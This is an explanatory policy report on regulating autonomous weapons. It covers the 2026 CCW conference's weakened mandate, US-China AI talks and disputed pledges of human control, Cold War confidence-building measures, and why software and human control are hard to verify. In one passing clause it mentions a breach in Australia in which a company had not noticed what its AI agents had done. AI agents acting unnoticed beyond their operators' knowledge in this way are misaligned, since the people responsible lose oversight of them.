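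Countries adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The bans and limits are in its protocols, which are separate agreements on particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an attacker must tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Soldiers also may not attack anyone who is wounded or surrendering. A Red Cross legal adviser quoted in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) doubts that a machine could recognise either condition. The Red Cross wants a binding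 agreement that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts the rest.

In 2023 the convention's members told a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. The members then had to decide what to do with it at a review conference in November, where they had three main proposals to consider.

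| Who proposed it | What would happen next |
|---|---|
| Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico | 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject | 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, and a draft protocol by 2028 |
| The United States | Five years to draft non-binding guidelines |

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, for a resolution calling on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it and nine countries abstained, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

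The vote slightly overstates support for a treaty, because a country that wanted only guidelines could also vote for "an instrument". *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules, while Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* puts the number at around 100. Either would be a comfortable majority, but a majority can't adopt a protocol under the consensus rule.

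### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It ended before dawn on 21 November after a night of arguing over a few words. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the changes in wording. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates new international law, so he isn't neutral about the result.

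| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and later one without that presumption |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
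| By 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Reports differ on who was to blame. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States but attributes the last objections to Russia alone. Reuters lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules but says Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. The Guardian, relayed in Romanian by Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, quotes diplomats who accused Russia of acting in bad faith and said American delegates had looked for a compromise. So Russia probably did most to weaken the final text, while the United States opposed a binding treaty but was willing to sign something short of one.

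The position of other military powers is also unclear. WGCU counts France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, but the Guardian lists both among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. The Guardian also reports that China was open to a new protocol.

The group of experts now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" because the way to a treaty "is still open", according to Anews. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* quotes a diplomat as saying that a protocol "remains a possibility". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Beatrice Fihn, the founder of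 Lex International, told the Associated Press that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

The new mandate goes further than the one from 2023, since the experts must now write an instrument instead of a list of elements for one. But the critics are right that Russia or the United States can still stop the instrument from becoming law. They could have done that even if the word "negotiate" had stayed in the mandate, because the members would still have needed consensus to adopt the finished protocol.

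Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the UN's consensus-based talks, as frustrated governments did with landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could have strict rules, but the countries that most need limiting would probably stay out.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have made faster progress, partly because they have promised less. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Beyond that, the leaders said only that they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They set no rule on conventional weapons and no way to verify either promise.

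Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Axios reported that Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed on the term. China's statement, carried by The Express Tribune, instead called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of the other term.

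Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. He said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The November steps also included a military working group.

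The most ambitious commitment, to human control of military AI, is also the least certain. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to it. The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the White House didn't answer a request for more detail, though Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". In Geneva, American officials said that the two leaders had discussed the need for human control, which is weaker than saying they had agreed on it.

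In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes the agreement in three ways that, on a plain reading, would allow very different things: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

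| Use of AI | Humans in any military decision | No autonomy in major actions | A human in the launch of major operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles by itself | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A general launches 1,000 drones that choose their own targets | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An AI system starts a missile attack on a city by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

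The United States already breaks the first version, because its warships have defences that can fire without a person approving each shot. The third version would change almost nothing, since no government is known to let software start a war. Chinese and American officers have no written version to follow yet, but Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put one in writing.

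### How confidence-building measures work

Most of the two countries' agreements are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. A government might give notice of a missile test so that nobody mistakes it for an attack, or keep a phone line open to explain an accident. Regular meetings also help, because officials who already know each other can resolve a problem faster.

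In the 1960s, American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft followed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet warships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. A captain on either side could have mistaken a collision for the start of an attack and opened fire.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Captains had to keep clear of each other, signal what they were about to do, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The navies told each other about incidents through their attachés and met every year to discuss them. Neither side needed inspectors, because a captain could see whether a nearby ship was following the rules.

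The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement let both navies keep every ship and gun they had, so it was much easier to sign than an arms control treaty limiting ships or weapons. But it couldn't stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

A channel also works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The new AI channel could fail in the same way. It could also go unused because a company hasn't yet noticed what its agents have done, as happened with the breach in Australia.

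### Why software is so hard to inspect

Arms control needs more proof than a hotline does, because a country that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rival has given it up too. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and inspectors later watched crews destroy missiles that neither side could rebuild quickly.

Technicians can change a drone's software in minutes. Suppose a country has 1,000 drones, and 100 of them run forbidden software that attacks without a person's approval. Inspectors who check 20 at random have about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 100. But if they have to name the 20 a day in advance, technicians can load the permitted version onto those drones overnight, and the chance falls almost to zero.

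Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the permitted program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. On later visits, they could check whether a drone still had the same program. But the fingerprint wouldn't show what the program does, and a government would be reluctant to let a rival read the program itself, because the rival could learn how to fool it. Finding the permitted program on one drone also wouldn't show that other drones have it.

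Human control is even harder to observe from outside. A drone can have a radio link and an approval button that nobody uses. If a swarm hits 50 targets in two seconds, no person approved each one separately, but a commander may have selected the whole group beforehand. If the attack is slower, observers can't even rule out that someone approved each target. A country could hand over records of who approved what, but it could also forge them, and an honest record may show only that an officer pressed a button after 20 seconds, not how carefully the officer considered the strike.

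Other things are easier to check, although none of them settles whether a weapon is under human control.

| What to check | How | What a rival could learn | How to hide something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Satellite pictures, electricity use, chip sales, visits to data centres | Whether a country could train a frontier model | Smuggle chips or spread them over many small sites |
| Testing practice | Exchange methods, or run the same test on each other's models | Whether developers look for known dangers | Present a safer version of the model |
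| Incident reports | Compare them with the victim's own records | Whether a country admits failures that others have seen | Say nothing about failures that nobody has seen |

Monitoring hardware is most promising for enforcing limits on building new frontier models. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would keep roughly 29,000 chips busy for 100 days if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The chips might draw 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes, which is hard to hide. This is why Scher and colleagues want to track chips to enforce a halt on superintelligence. But the finished model may run on a single server, and the software that guides a drone fits on a small chip inside it, so an inspector would learn very little about autonomous weapons by counting data centres.

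Exchanging test methods could help rival states even if neither trusted the other, because each could use a good method on its own models. But a test for dangerous hacking skills can also show a rival how to train a model in those skills. Exchanging incident reports gives away less and is the easiest way to start.

### Whether rivals would keep their word

Neither Washington nor Beijing gains from a war started by a false alarm or a runaway AI agent, so they share an interest in preventing one even while they compete. Bessent made this argument when he said that human control had "nothing to do with competition", four days after his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Cold War history supports this view, since the American and Soviet navies kept their agreement while preparing to fight each other.

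A sceptic would say that an agreement restrains only the states that comply with it. A democracy that signs a ban may follow it because journalists and courts can expose cheating, while a dictatorship cheats in secret. WGCU reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio expressed a similar doubt in November, when he warned against "quoting laws to men with swords".

The more a country could gain by cheating on an agreement, the more likely detection has to be for it to comply. Suppose a country would lose 50 if caught, through lost trade or a rival's response, and gain 10 if not caught. It should comply if the chance of detection is above one in six. If it would instead gain 100, because cheating might decide a war, the chance has to be above two in three. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning helps explain why countries could agree to ban blinding lasers in 1995 and why autonomous weapons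 are harder to limit. Armies could easily do without blinding lasers, but autonomous guidance seems to have made drones in Ukraine much more effective.

The history of the treaty banning landmines supports both sides of the argument. The United States never joined, but over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile, so a treaty may influence countries outside it. Then in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced that they were leaving because they feared Russia. They followed the treaty's procedure for withdrawal, so it could do little to keep them in.

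Mutual sabotage, the alternative that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, also depends on detecting violations. Some limits are worth keeping even if a rival cheats. A government that keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons protects itself from its own software's mistakes, whatever China or Russia does. It would give up much more by keeping people in charge of every drone, because an enemy can cut drones off from their operators by jamming the radio links.
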